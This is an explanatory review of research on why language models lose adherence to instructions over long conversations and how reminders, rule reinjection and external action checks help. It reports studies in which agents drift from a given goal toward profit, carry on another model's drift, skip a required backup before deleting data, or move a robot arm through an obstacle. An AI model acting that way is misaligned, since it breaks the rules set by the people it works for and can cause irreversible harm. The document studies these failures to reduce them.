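Sinha and colleagues give a formula for the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of having made no errors falls to *s*. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, that number is ln *s* / ln *p*. When *p* is 0.98, the chance of no errors falls to 50 percent after about 34 steps. Halving the risk of error at each step, so that *p* is 0.99, doubles this to about 69 steps. A reminder that lowers the risk slightly can therefore help a lot in a long task, even though the agent will probably still violate the instruction eventually.

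Shen and colleagues prove when a violation becomes certain. Let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the lowest that the risk can be on the first occasion, the second and so on, given any history without a violation so far. The probability of staying safe through *n* occasions is then at most

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₙ).

Because 1 − *x* is never larger than *e* to the power of −*x*, this product is at most *e* to the power of −(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ). If that sum grows without limit as the occasions continue, the probability of staying safe approaches zero. The proof doesn't require the occasions to be independent.

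An agent that has some risk of breaking a rule on every occasion may still never break it. If the risk is 1/2 on the first occasion, then 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum of the risks never exceeds 1, and the agent has a 29 percent chance of never breaking the rule. If the risk shrinks more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum grows without limit. The chance of no violation through *n* occasions is then 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero, so the agent is certain to break the rule eventually. A reminder that keeps the risk low but steady therefore can't prevent an eventual violation. The risk has to keep falling fast enough, or something outside the model has to block forbidden actions before they take effect.

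Real tasks end, so calculating the risk of a violation over a finite number of opportunities is usually more useful than knowing that one would eventually be certain. The calculation should use the number of occasions on which the agent could break the rule, which may be much smaller than the number of turns. Context length matters here only if it changes the risk on each occasion, which Shen and colleagues treat as possible but not inevitable.

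### What each cause predicts

Better adherence in a fresh context is poor evidence of habituation, because dilution, imitation and deletion all predict it too. Testing repetition and delay is more informative, because habituation and dilution predict opposite effects for each.

A long session dilutes a rule, adds old mistakes to the context and makes compaction more likely, so several causes can operate at once. To isolate the effect of repetition, an experimenter would have to keep the context's length the same by putting neutral text in place of the extra reminders, check that the rule is still in the context, and report violations per opportunity to break the rule.

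The table applies these predictions to a language model. "Delay" means more unrelated text, because clock time has no effect, and "fresh context" means a new context that contains the rule. Each prediction is for one cause acting alone.

| Cause | Repeating the rule | Delay | Rewording the rule | Fresh context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Each reminder does less than the last | The next reminder works better | Part of the response returns | Full response returns |
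| Dilution of attention | Strengthens the rule | Weakens the rule | Little change, if the new wording draws as much attention | Strengthens the rule |
| Imitation of earlier replies | Helps if the model complies, may backfire if it doesn't | The existing pattern continues, good or bad | Little change, unless it leads the model to comply | Removes the pattern, good or bad |
| Loss through summarising | Helps if a copy survives or comes after the cut | Makes loss more likely, with no recovery afterwards | Little change, unless the summary is more likely to keep the new wording | Restores the rule |
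| More chances to break the rule | No change in the risk per occasion | No change in the risk per occasion | No change in the risk per occasion | No change in the risk per occasion, and the total across contexts keeps rising |

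## Experiments in which a rule is stated once and the context grows

Most experiments on long contexts give a language model a rule once, usually near the start, and check whether it still follows the rule as more text is added. They measure instruction decay, a fall in adherence as the context grows. They can't measure habituation, because the rule appears only once whether the model is tested at turn 5 or turn 25.

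In an early experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. One might be told to reply in French, for example, and the other to sound joyful. To test a chatbot at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt as the rounds went on, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. The LLaMA chatbot also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it had never seen, presumably by imitating the partner's messages.

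Li and colleagues also tracked attention in a smaller LLaMA model. The share of attention going to the system prompt fell from one turn to the next but barely changed within a turn. If each new token received an equal share, the prompt's share would have fallen steadily within turns too. Attention and adherence declined together, but the researchers don't treat this as proof that one caused the other.

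### Eight formatting rules in a debugging session

In spring 2026, Gamage tested 12 models in 4,416 simulated conversations about a web application with connection problems. At turn 2, the model opened a policy file and acknowledged its eight rules about the format of replies. The rules appeared nowhere else. The user then asked for various checks and, after turn 5, just told the model to continue. Depending on the trial, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and a program checked the report against each rule.

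Only four of the models have rule-by-rule results. One, Gemma 4 31B, obeyed every rule in every trial that had no added material. For the other three, the table shows the percentage of reports that obeyed each rule at turns 5 and 25, again without added material. Each figure comes from 30 trials.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required: end with an audit marker | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 |
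| Required: begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 |
| Required: include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 |
| Forbidden: bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 |
| Forbidden: headings marked with # | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Forbidden: first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |
| Forbidden: code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
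| Forbidden: the word "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 |

Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 22 of 30 reports at turn 5 but only 6 of 30 at turn 25, though it always included the incident number. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and Qwen 3.5's was just as steep. Nemotron's drop, from 23 reports to 19, could easily be due to chance.

For the remaining eight models, the available figure is the share of trials in which the report broke at least one rule. GPT-4o-mini broke a rule in every trial and GPT-4o in nearly every trial, starting at turn 5, so they failed from the beginning rather than gradually. Between turns 5 and 25, without added material, the share rose from 16 to 27 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 3 to 47 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures don't show which kind of rule the models broke.

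### Do prohibitions decay while requirements persist?

Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less reliably as the rule gets further back in the context, but keep following requirements. This would be worrying if it held generally, since many safety rules are prohibitions, such as rules against disclosing passwords or running untrusted code. An operator who checked only that required text still appeared would not notice that the model had started breaking prohibitions.

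The rule-by-rule results support a much narrower claim. Counting Gemma, adherence was still 93 percent or higher at turn 25 in 15 of the 20 combinations of a model and a prohibition. Most of the decay comes from the rule about bullet points. At turn 25, Qwen's average adherence was 78 percent for the requirements and 79 percent for the prohibitions. At turn 5, Nemotron followed the requirements only 46 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the prohibitions, but its adherence to the requirements later improved.

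The statistics also give only weak support for a general law. For Mistral, Gamage reports a p-value below 10<sup>−33</sup> for whether the model breaks prohibitions more often than requirements at a given depth, but the p-value for whether that gap widens with depth is 0.040.

Even the rule about bullet points isn't purely a prohibition, because the policy file worded it as "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points." The rules also differed in how hard they were to follow in this task. A detailed report is likely to include lists, but it can easily do without the word "however", and an incident report would normally include an incident number anyway. Gamage classed the bullet-point and incident-number rules as equally hard, but didn't test the models without any rules, so there is no way to check this. Gamage also didn't control for length, and longer reports have more places where a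 bullet point could appear.

A rule's content may affect compliance more than whether it is phrased as a prohibition. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes an experiment that put identical instructions in several places, including the system prompt, the user's message and a tool's description. An instruction's content explained about 36 percent of the variation in compliance, and its placement about 9 percent. Compliance was lowest, at 26 percent, for instructions in a tool's description. Gamage's rules also came from outside the system prompt, so the same rules might have been followed for longer inside it.

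Gamage attributes the decay mainly to dilution of attention, but acknowledges that imitation of earlier replies could also explain much of the pattern, since only an obeyed requirement leaves an example to copy. Gamage argues that imitation can't fully explain the decay, because some models were unreliable even on requirements, which imitation should have reinforced. But a model that leaves out the audit marker at first has few examples to copy, so early failures are consistent with imitation too. Imitation also explains Nemotron's improvement better than dilution does, since each reply that included the incident number would have made the next more likely to include it.

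Other results are harder to explain by imitation. Mistral never used code blocks in its reports at turn 5, but used them in nearly half of them at turn 25. It may have copied violations from the turns in between, but something else must have caused the first ones. Perhaps the investigation had by then produced more code and logs to quote.

In another condition, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which raised the average context at turn 5 from about 2,600 tokens to 12,600. At that turn, Qwen followed the bullet-point rule 60 percent of the time without the descriptions and 10 percent with them. Mistral followed it 73 percent of the time without them and 50 percent with them. The models had written only a few replies by then, so imitation probably explains little of the difference. But Gamage didn't run the control with neutral filler on either model, so the cause could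 be the content of the descriptions rather than their length. By turn 25, Mistral followed the rule 20 percent of the time with or without the descriptions.

To separate the two causes, Gamage suggests testing models late in a conversation after replacing their earlier replies with perfectly compliant ones.

### Keeping the length fixed and changing the history

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, ran essentially this test on four open models from 2024. Of their 28 instructions, 13 were style requirements, such as starting each response with "Indeed", and the other 15, which they classed as security or alignment, were mostly bans on particular words or letters. Each conversation had the instruction in the first message, then ordinary questions and answers, and finally a test question at turn 10, 25 or 50. For half of the test questions, the natural answer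 would break the rule, as when the model was asked the colour of grass after a ban on "green". Even the longest conversations averaged under 5,000 tokens, which is very short by current standards.

In one version, the earlier answers came unaltered from a public dataset. The table shows the percentage of test answers that satisfied the instruction when it was in the first message and when it never appeared in the conversation.

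| Model and type of instruction | Stated, turn 10 | Stated, turn 50 | Never stated, turn 10 | Never stated, turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, style | 45 | 28 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B, security and alignment | 78 | 68 | 65 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B, style | 68 | 42 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 27B, security and alignment | 72 | 69 | 63 | 63 |

Here adherence to the style requirements fell further than adherence to the bans, the reverse of Gamage's result. But adherence to the bans had less room to fall. Models satisfied more than 60 percent of the bans even when they weren't stated, because most answers wouldn't have contained the forbidden word anyway. In Llama 3 70B, stating a ban raised adherence by only 13 percentage points at turn 10 and 5 at turn 50, while stating a style requirement raised it by 38 points and then 25. By this measure the bans lost more than half of their effect and the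 requirements about a third. But in Gemma 2 27B, the two lost similar proportions, with the effect of the bans shrinking from 9 points to 6 and that of the requirements from 65 to 39. Each figure for the bans is based on 150 answers, so differences of a few points could be chance.

The two studies may disagree because their models had different earlier answers to copy. An ordinary answer almost never starts with "Indeed", so by turn 50 the context contained dozens of answers that broke a style requirement, but most of those answers satisfied the bans by accident. Gamage's models wrote their own replies and often followed the requirements from the start, so their earlier replies were good examples.

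Robinette and colleagues then edited the earlier answers so that all of them followed the instruction or all of them broke it. The two versions were almost the same length, so any difference in results must come from the examples. The next table gives the percentage of test answers that followed the instruction, across all 28 instructions combined.

| Model | Earlier answers comply, turn 10 → 50 | Earlier answers violate, turn 10 → 50 |
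|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 68 → 63 | 16 → 14 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 77 → 64 | 55 → 43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71 → 65 | 30 → 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83 → 78 | 59 → 16 |

When the history contained compliant answers, adherence fell by only 5 to 14 points as the conversation grew longer. At turn 50, the gap between histories with compliant answers and histories with violations was 21 to 61 points. Imitation therefore had a much larger effect than distance in these conversations, especially in Llama 3 70B, where violations accumulated. In Gemma 2 27B, however, adherence fell by a similar amount with either history, which suggests that distance caused most of that model's decline.

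Earlier answers that followed an instruction can also hide its loss, because models can pick up the rule from those answers. When a conversation never stated the rule but all the earlier answers followed it, the models still satisfied it 45 to 59 percent of the time at turn 50, compared with about 35 percent after ordinary answers.

Robinette and colleagues wrote the conversations in advance, so the models were imitating text they hadn't produced. The instructions were also in a user message, so the results may differ for a system prompt.

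### Agents that have to keep to a goal

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the hardest setting, the system prompt told the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. After that, the agent had to return to the original goal without being told and sell its polluting stocks, while receiving emails and news stories that favoured profit.

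Of the four models tested, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, even without the emails and news. In a simpler setting with outside pressure but no change of goal, adding to the original instruction that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated drift.

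Arike and colleagues tested whether distance caused the drift by replacing the whole profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, but Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell its old stocks. This is fairly good evidence that distance alone does little, though a single token repeated thousands of times may be easy to ignore. Gamage used varied neutral filler for that reason.

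Arike and colleagues also tested imitation by replacing the agents' earlier messages with random strings. Agents with more random strings in their history pursued their goal less well afterwards. Models that drifted most in this test also tended to drift most in the original setting, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

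The agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy stocks they should have avoided. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever bought the wrong stocks after the profit phase, but the longer that phase lasted, the more of its old stocks it kept. The system prompt explicitly required the sale, so the agents neglected a requirement more than they broke a prohibition. A sale that happens only once leaves no series of examples for the model to copy, whereas writing "STATUS:" at the top of every reply does.

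In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under outside pressure alone, these models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o mini still drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini resisted consistently. The context was equally long in the runs where nearly all the models succeeded, so the inherited example caused these failures.

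In another of their tests, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then edited the original system prompt to ask for low emissions instead, leaving the model's own history in context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Imitation is a natural explanation for the failures, but a model might also detect the conflict between its instructions and its past actions and treat the history as the better guide.

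How easily a model recovers also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put patients in a prescribed order, most of the newer models that took over from GPT-4o mini soon returned to the correct goal. Menon and colleagues suggest that the task's simpler choices may have helped.

The advantage of reasoning models may be limited, because reasoning adds text between an instruction and the answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters followed instructions less well when researchers forced it to reason for longer. One possible explanation is that the instruction was then further from the answer. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that in larger models the benefits of reasoning usually outweigh this drawback.

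Agents also fail at long tasks for reasons that have little to do with forgetting. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured whether agents completed chains of up to 32 dependent steps. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. When the researchers limited the context, the odds fell faster, with each doubling multiplying them by about 0.50. If a long context had been the main problem, limiting it should have helped. The experiment measured task success rather than adherence to a rule, and cutting the context may have removed information the agents needed. Even so, the result is a reason not to attribute every late failure to distance from the instructions.

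### A robot arm and an obstacle

*SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that controlled a simulated robot arm by writing code. The model had to move an object without touching an obstacle, such as a wine bottle. The prompt stated this constraint at the start of an episode that could last hundreds of steps. With a library of stored skills to draw on, GPT-5.5 left the obstacle undisturbed in 44 percent of episodes and GPT-6 Astra in 34 percent.

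Xu and colleagues warn that a constraint near the start of the context may lose influence as tool results and images accumulate after it. This is plausible, but they didn't vary how much context followed the constraint, so their experiment doesn't test it. Their observations point to a different cause. The agents mentioned the obstacle in their reasoning, which they couldn't have done if they had lost track of the constraint, and then moved the arm straight through it.

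The stored skills are a more likely cause, because the agents had acquired them in scenes without obstacles and tended to reuse them unchanged. When the obstacle stood close to the target, GPT-6 Astra avoided it in 51 percent of episodes without the skills and 19 percent with them. Some of that difference may arise because an agent without skills often failed before its arm got near the obstacle. Researchers could isolate the effect of distance from the rule by comparing short and long episodes that end with the same movement.

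Xu and colleagues greatly reduced the collisions by having the agent plan each route in advance and having an external program check it. With this system, GPT-6 Astra left the obstacle undisturbed in 92 percent of episodes. The check works even if the model stops taking the constraint into account, so it helps against both forgetting and badly chosen skills.

### Rules in the context and behaviour from training

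The rules in all these experiments existed only in the context. A model's refusal to help someone build a weapon, by contrast, comes largely from training, which shaped the model's parameters. The model uses those parameters to calculate every token, so they don't get further away as the context grows.

Gamage deliberately chose formatting rules that safety training doesn't cover. Many models have probably learned in training to be careful with passwords, so a rule against revealing them may decay more slowly than a rule against bullet points. Models get no such training on a company's private rule, such as never naming a certain supplier, so it may decay more like the formatting rules. Gamage sees testing real security rules as the next step.

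Salmani and Lewis (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that trained safety behaviour can also weaken in long hostile conversations. A test of real security rules would therefore need a condition that leaves the rule out of the context, like the one Robinette and colleagues included. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a decline in trained caution for a decline in the rule's effect, or miss a decline in the rule's effect because strong training keeps the model cautious.

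## Experiments that repeat the rule to the model

If a rule loses influence as the context grows, the obvious remedy is to state it again. Software can do this by reinjection, which adds the full text of the rule to the context again. A shorter option is a generic reminder, which tells the model to remember its instructions without repeating them. Gamage advises developers to restate rules, but that experiment did not test the advice, because the rules appeared only once in each of its three arms.

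Other researchers have tested restating the rule. Doing it once fairly clearly helps, but it is much less clear whether the tenth restatement helps as much as the first, which is what matters for habituation.

### Resuming a task after an interruption

Shen and colleagues wrote 103 scenarios in which an agent has to take a precaution before doing something risky. In one, a user asks the agent to back up a file of experimental data before deleting it. The conversation moves on to the literature of Kyoto and to Bauhaus architecture, and later the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file. The scenarios cover six kinds of work, including email, finance and running scripts, and nobody in them tries to trick the agent.

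The researchers ran every scenario in four versions, five times per model. The history before the second request was either short or long, and the second request either restated the safety rule or left it out. The long histories contained 56 to 160 messages but only about 6,000 tokens, which is short by current standards. A program then checked whether the agent finished the task and whether it took the precaution first. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

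| Model | Short history, rule restated | Short history, not restated | Long history, rule restated | Long history, not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

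GPT-5.5 acted less safely only when the history was long and the user didn't restate the rule. With the rule restated, it completed 88.7 percent of tasks safely after a long history, about the same as after a short one, so the long history didn't make it worse at the tasks themselves. Llama-3.1-8B didn't follow this pattern, but it failed so many tasks that its results are weak evidence about the effect of rules.

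An agent could reasonably infer that a user who asks again for the deletion without mentioning the backup no longer wants the backup. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 almost never skipped the precaution when the same request came after a short history. The intervening conversation may still have made this interpretation seem more natural, in which case the agent remembered the rule but thought it no longer applied.

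In these scenarios, restating a rule once in the message requesting the action restored nearly all of its effect. But the agents received each rule at most twice, so they had little repetition to habituate to.

### Pointing to a rule or stating it

A generic reminder is attractive because the developer doesn't need to know which rule applies. Shen and colleagues compared it with several alternatives on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, using the scenarios with a long history and no restatement. The table shows how often the agent finished the task unsafely and how often it finished safely. In the remaining runs, it didn't finish.

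| Help given to the agent | Unsafe (%) | Safe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 47.0 |
| Generic reminder | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| Summary in place of the history | 35.3 | 56.9 |
| Three old messages found by word search | 16.5 | 57.5 |
| Software restores the specific rule | 4.3 | 76.3 |
| User restates the rule | 2.5 | 82.5 |
| Software checks each action, no reminder | 2.1 | 77.1 |
| Software restores the rule and checks each action | 1.9 | 81.2 |

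The generic reminder told the agent to "recover and follow every still-valid user requirement from the conversation" before using its tools. It lowered the unsafe rate by about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance given how much results varied between runs. The system prompt in every version already told the agent to follow all still-valid instructions, so the reminder mostly repeated an instruction that hadn't worked the first time.

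Restoring the specific rule worked far better. Another language model read each user message as it arrived and stored any safety rule it found, along with the situations the rule covered. When a later request matched one of those situations, the software added the rule to the request. This worked about as well as having the user restate the rule, so it doesn't seem to matter much whether a person or a program restates it.

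Even a crude search for old messages that shared words with the new request roughly halved the unsafe rate, presumably because it often retrieved the original instruction. By contrast, the unsafe rate was still 31.8 percent when DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, listed the conversation's requirements and criticised the agent's proposed action. Shen and colleagues suggest that the critic gave too much weight to the current request, and an old rule missing from its list couldn't inform its criticism.

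The agent completed more tasks unsafely with a summary than without help because it finished more tasks overall, 92 percent compared with 78 percent. The unsafe share of finished tasks fell only slightly, from 40 percent without help to 38 percent with the summary.

Pointing to a rule might fail for at least two reasons. The model may not find the right rule among thousands of tokens, or it may find the rule and not apply it. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) provides evidence of the second problem from six-turn brainstorming conversations, in which models broke constraints that they could still restate correctly. The longest conversation filled only 6.3 percent of the model's maximum context, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Some of the models may have treated the user's latest message as overriding the original brief. Other language models scored adherence to the constraints,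 and how often a model seemed to know the rule it was breaking depended on which model did the scoring.

Telling a model to remember a rule it already knows adds nothing, but stating the rule beside the request may still help by making clear that the rule applies to this action. The success of the word search in Shen and colleagues' scenarios suggests that finding the rule was a large part of the problem. But the search also placed the old message next to the new request, so it could instead have helped by making clear that the rule applied.

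The check on each action, combined with the restored rule, reduced GPT-5.5's unsafe completions from 12.4 percent to none in 515 runs and raised safe completions from 76.3 to 94.0 percent. The check works only for rules that the software has correctly recognised and turned into a test.

### Keeping a model in character

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared reminders for an instruction that covers a whole manner of speaking. One language model played a student with ADHD, a condition that affects attention and impulse control, telling a friend about the school day. Another model played the friend. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them the student's. The experiment used four models in the student's role and two levels of severity.

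After every four turns, four language models rated the student's latest messages from 0 to 3 on each of 18 symptoms, for a maximum total of 54. Without intervention, the average total fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the seventh. This decline reflects persona drift, in which a model gradually stops behaving like the character in its instructions.

The researchers tried three interventions. The first repeated the full persona description. The second was a fixed two-sentence reminder beginning "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt." In the third, a separate monitoring model identified which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and wrote a new instruction of two to four sentences for that point in the conversation. They used the first two either on a schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings, or whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points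 from its starting level. They used the third only in response to drift.

The table shows average scores and how much each intervention slowed the decline after the second rating, the earliest point at which it could have any effect.

| Intervention | Timing | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Fixed reminder | Schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
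| Fixed reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full reinjection | Schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full reinjection | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction for the current lapse | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Reinjection beat the fixed reminder overall, but the difference was modest and not significant at either severity level alone. The fixed reminder had no significant effect on the moderate persona's decline. Waiting for drift had no clear benefit over a fixed schedule, which used three interventions, compared with a median of four for reinjection after drift and five for the reminder.

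The 87 percent figure needs more caution because the monitoring model saw ratings for the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure success. Its instructions may have raised the score without making the student more convincing. The monitoring model's target was also the student's behaviour at the first rating, which may not have matched the persona description. The instruction combined fresh ratings, recent dialogue and an extra model's work, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

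A falling score may not always mean that the model has lost track of the persona, either. The judges rated only the latest few messages, and a student who has already told a friend about missing the homework deadline has little reason to mention it again. An instruction to show more restlessness in the next reply would raise the score even if the model had never lost track of the persona.

### How long one reminder lasts

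The software in this experiment inserted each reminder as a temporary message and removed it after the model wrote one reply. The reminders left no trace in the context except through the student's replies. When the third reminder arrived, the model could not read the first two, so the experiment couldn't detect habituation to accumulated reminders.

The fixed-schedule results from Leins and colleagues give a rough measure of how quickly a reminder's effect fades. The score fell by an average of 0.55 points across intervals with a reminder and rose by 0.82 across intervals with a reinjection. Across intervals without an intervention, it fell by about 5 points in both groups. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the intervals without an intervention include the steep initial decline. But the saw-tooth pattern suggests that most of the benefit disappeared once the message was gone.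 The improved reply stayed in the conversation, but a single good example evidently wasn't enough to keep later replies in character.

To see whether more frequent reminders would help, the researchers ran another 400 conversations with five interventions instead of three, one after each rating from the second to the sixth. At the sixth rating, the model did better on the more frequent schedule, by 3.4 points with the reminder and 4.6 with reinjection. But only the model on the more frequent schedule had just received an intervention.

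The last rating is a fairer comparison because an intervention had just occurred on both schedules. With reminders, the score was 12.2 after five and 10.9 after three. With reinjections, it was 13.6 after five and 13.2 after three. So the two extra interventions earlier in the conversation added very little by the end, though they did no visible harm. This fits a series of short-lived boosts better than a lasting improvement. The researchers ran the two schedules separately and treat the comparison as exploratory.

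Dongre and colleagues offer a simple equation for this kind of rise and fall. It describes the gap they measured between a model's predictions and GPT-4.1's:

next gap = current gap + systematic change + random noise − effect of any reminder

Suppose the systematic change adds 10 points each turn and removes half of the current gap. Without noise, the gap settles at 20, where the two cancel out. One reminder worth 4 points lowers it to 16, and it then climbs back toward 20, reaching 18 and then 19 over the next two turns. The same reminder every turn would keep it at 12. In this example, an occasional reminder lowers the gap temporarily, and lowering it in the long run takes continued reminders. With habituation, each reminder would lower the gap by less than the one before.

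The experiments were too short to test for that. In the more realistic one, models played customers of a shop or an airline, and the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. This reduced the average gap over the whole conversation by 6 to 12 percent for the three models tested. Another language model's rating of how well the customer kept to the goal rose by 0.5 to 0.7 on a five-point scale. These averages include the turns before the first reminder, so they understate the reminders' effect. The gap usually dropped straight after a reminder, but sometimes grew again afterwards.

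The estimates of the gap's long-run level are less convincing than the evidence for an immediate drop after a reminder. Dongre and colleagues report that reminders lowered this level consistently, but while the estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. The fitted equation for the smaller model with reminders also doesn't describe a stable level. Its slope is −2.44, so a gap 1 point above the estimated equilibrium would be 1.44 points below it at the next turn and 2.1 points above it at the turn after that, and the swings would keep growing. The slopes for the larger model are close to −1, which is what random values unrelated from one turn to the next would produce.

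### Restating a rule after a violation

Software could also repeat a rule only after the model breaks it. Robinette and colleagues tested this with the four open models and 28 instructions from their work on edited histories. They gave a model a conversation in which every earlier answer followed the instruction except one, five turns before the test question. The model then wrote its own answers to a few ordinary questions. Whenever an answer broke the instruction, the next user message restated it.

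Averaged over conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns, restating the instruction raised adherence from 46 to 78 percent in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 4 to 7 percentage points in the other three models. Adding an explanation of what had gone wrong gave similar results. Gemma 2 27B benefited most in long conversations. Its adherence without restatement was 74 percent at 10 turns and 32 percent at 50, while with restatement it stayed between 76 and 79 percent at every length.

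Two other remedies help to explain this result. One rewrote each violating answer so that it complied, which removed the bad example without adding a reminder. This raised Gemma 2 27B's adherence only to 52 percent, so reduced attention to the instruction seems to have been a bigger problem for that model than copying the violation. The other remedy gave the instruction a fixed 60 percent of the attention weight, without adding any text. It raised adherence to 83 percent, which is good evidence that dilution caused much of the decline in this model.

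The attention method lowered Gemma 7B's adherence from 57 to 41 percent, mainly because the model often avoided answering the question. When the researchers gave the instruction a larger share of attention, the model produced mostly gibberish. Restating a rule in words is at least a less disruptive way to increase its influence.

Repeating a rule can still backfire, because a ban on a word has to mention the word. One method restated the instruction, explained the violation and supplied a corrected answer in one message. In Gemma 7B, this lowered adherence to the security and alignment instructions, mostly bans on words or letters, from 61 to 44 percent in conversations of 10 turns. Robinette and colleagues attribute the drop to repeated exposure to the forbidden words. The two larger models showed no drop at that length, so the problem may be limited to weak models.

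### When the copies stay in the context

In another experiment, the closest to a test of habituation, Robinette and colleagues put the instruction in every user message, including the test question, and left all the copies in the conversation. By turn 50, the model could read 50 copies, the last one right beside the question. As before, the model's earlier answers either all followed the instruction or all broke it.

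The table gives the percentage of test answers that followed the instruction. The "gain" columns show the difference, in percentage points, from stating the instruction only in the first message.

| Model | Earlier answers comply, turn 10 → 50 | Gain at turn 50 | Earlier answers violate, turn 10 → 50 | Gain at turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 66 → 57 | −6 | 12 → 11 | −2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 78 → 69 | +5 | 59 → 43 | +1 |
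| Llama 3 8B | 86 → 84 | +19 | 54 → 22 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 92 → 85 | +8 | 76 → 31 | +15 |

In conversations where its earlier answers had violated the instruction, Llama 3 70B followed it 76 percent of the time with 10 copies and 31 percent with 50, even though the latest copy was always in the message it was answering. When the earlier answers had complied, it still followed the instruction 85 percent of the time with 50 copies, so habituation to the repeated copies does not by itself explain the drop.

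The two versions repeated the text equally often and differed only in the example set by the earlier answers, so imitation can explain the difference between 31 and 85 percent, but habituation to the repeated text can't. An instruction has little effect the fiftieth time if the previous 49 answers in the conversation didn't follow it, but it still works if they did.

Repeating the instruction mostly helped. In the three models other than Gemma 7B, stating it in every message gave adherence at least as high as stating it once, regardless of the earlier answers. The benefit didn't shrink noticeably as copies accumulated. With unedited answers from the dataset, Llama 3 70B gained 12 points from repetition at turn 10 and 11 points at turn 50. Gemma 2 27B gained 7 points at both lengths, and Llama 3 8B gained 10 and then 14. Gemma 7B did slightly worse with repetition in some conditions, but the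 differences are small enough to be due to chance.

These comparisons don't rule out a weaker kind of habituation. Even with compliant answers, adherence fell by 2 to 9 points between turns 10 and 50, and either the growing number of copies or the growing length of the conversation could have caused the fall. The experiment also didn't test the instruction in the final message alone, after 49 messages without it. If that single late copy worked better than the last of 50, the earlier copies must have weakened the last one. Stating the instruction only at the start can't replace this test, because that single copy is also far from the final message.

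None of the experiments with reminders measured the effect of each additional reminder while the earlier ones remained in the context. Leins and colleagues deleted their reminders after one reply, Dongre and colleagues gave two reminders per conversation, and Robinette and colleagues tested either one copy or a copy in every message. Wang varied the number of copies within a single input, but the repeated text consisted of nouns, not reminders.

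## Reminders and forgotten instructions in deployed AI systems

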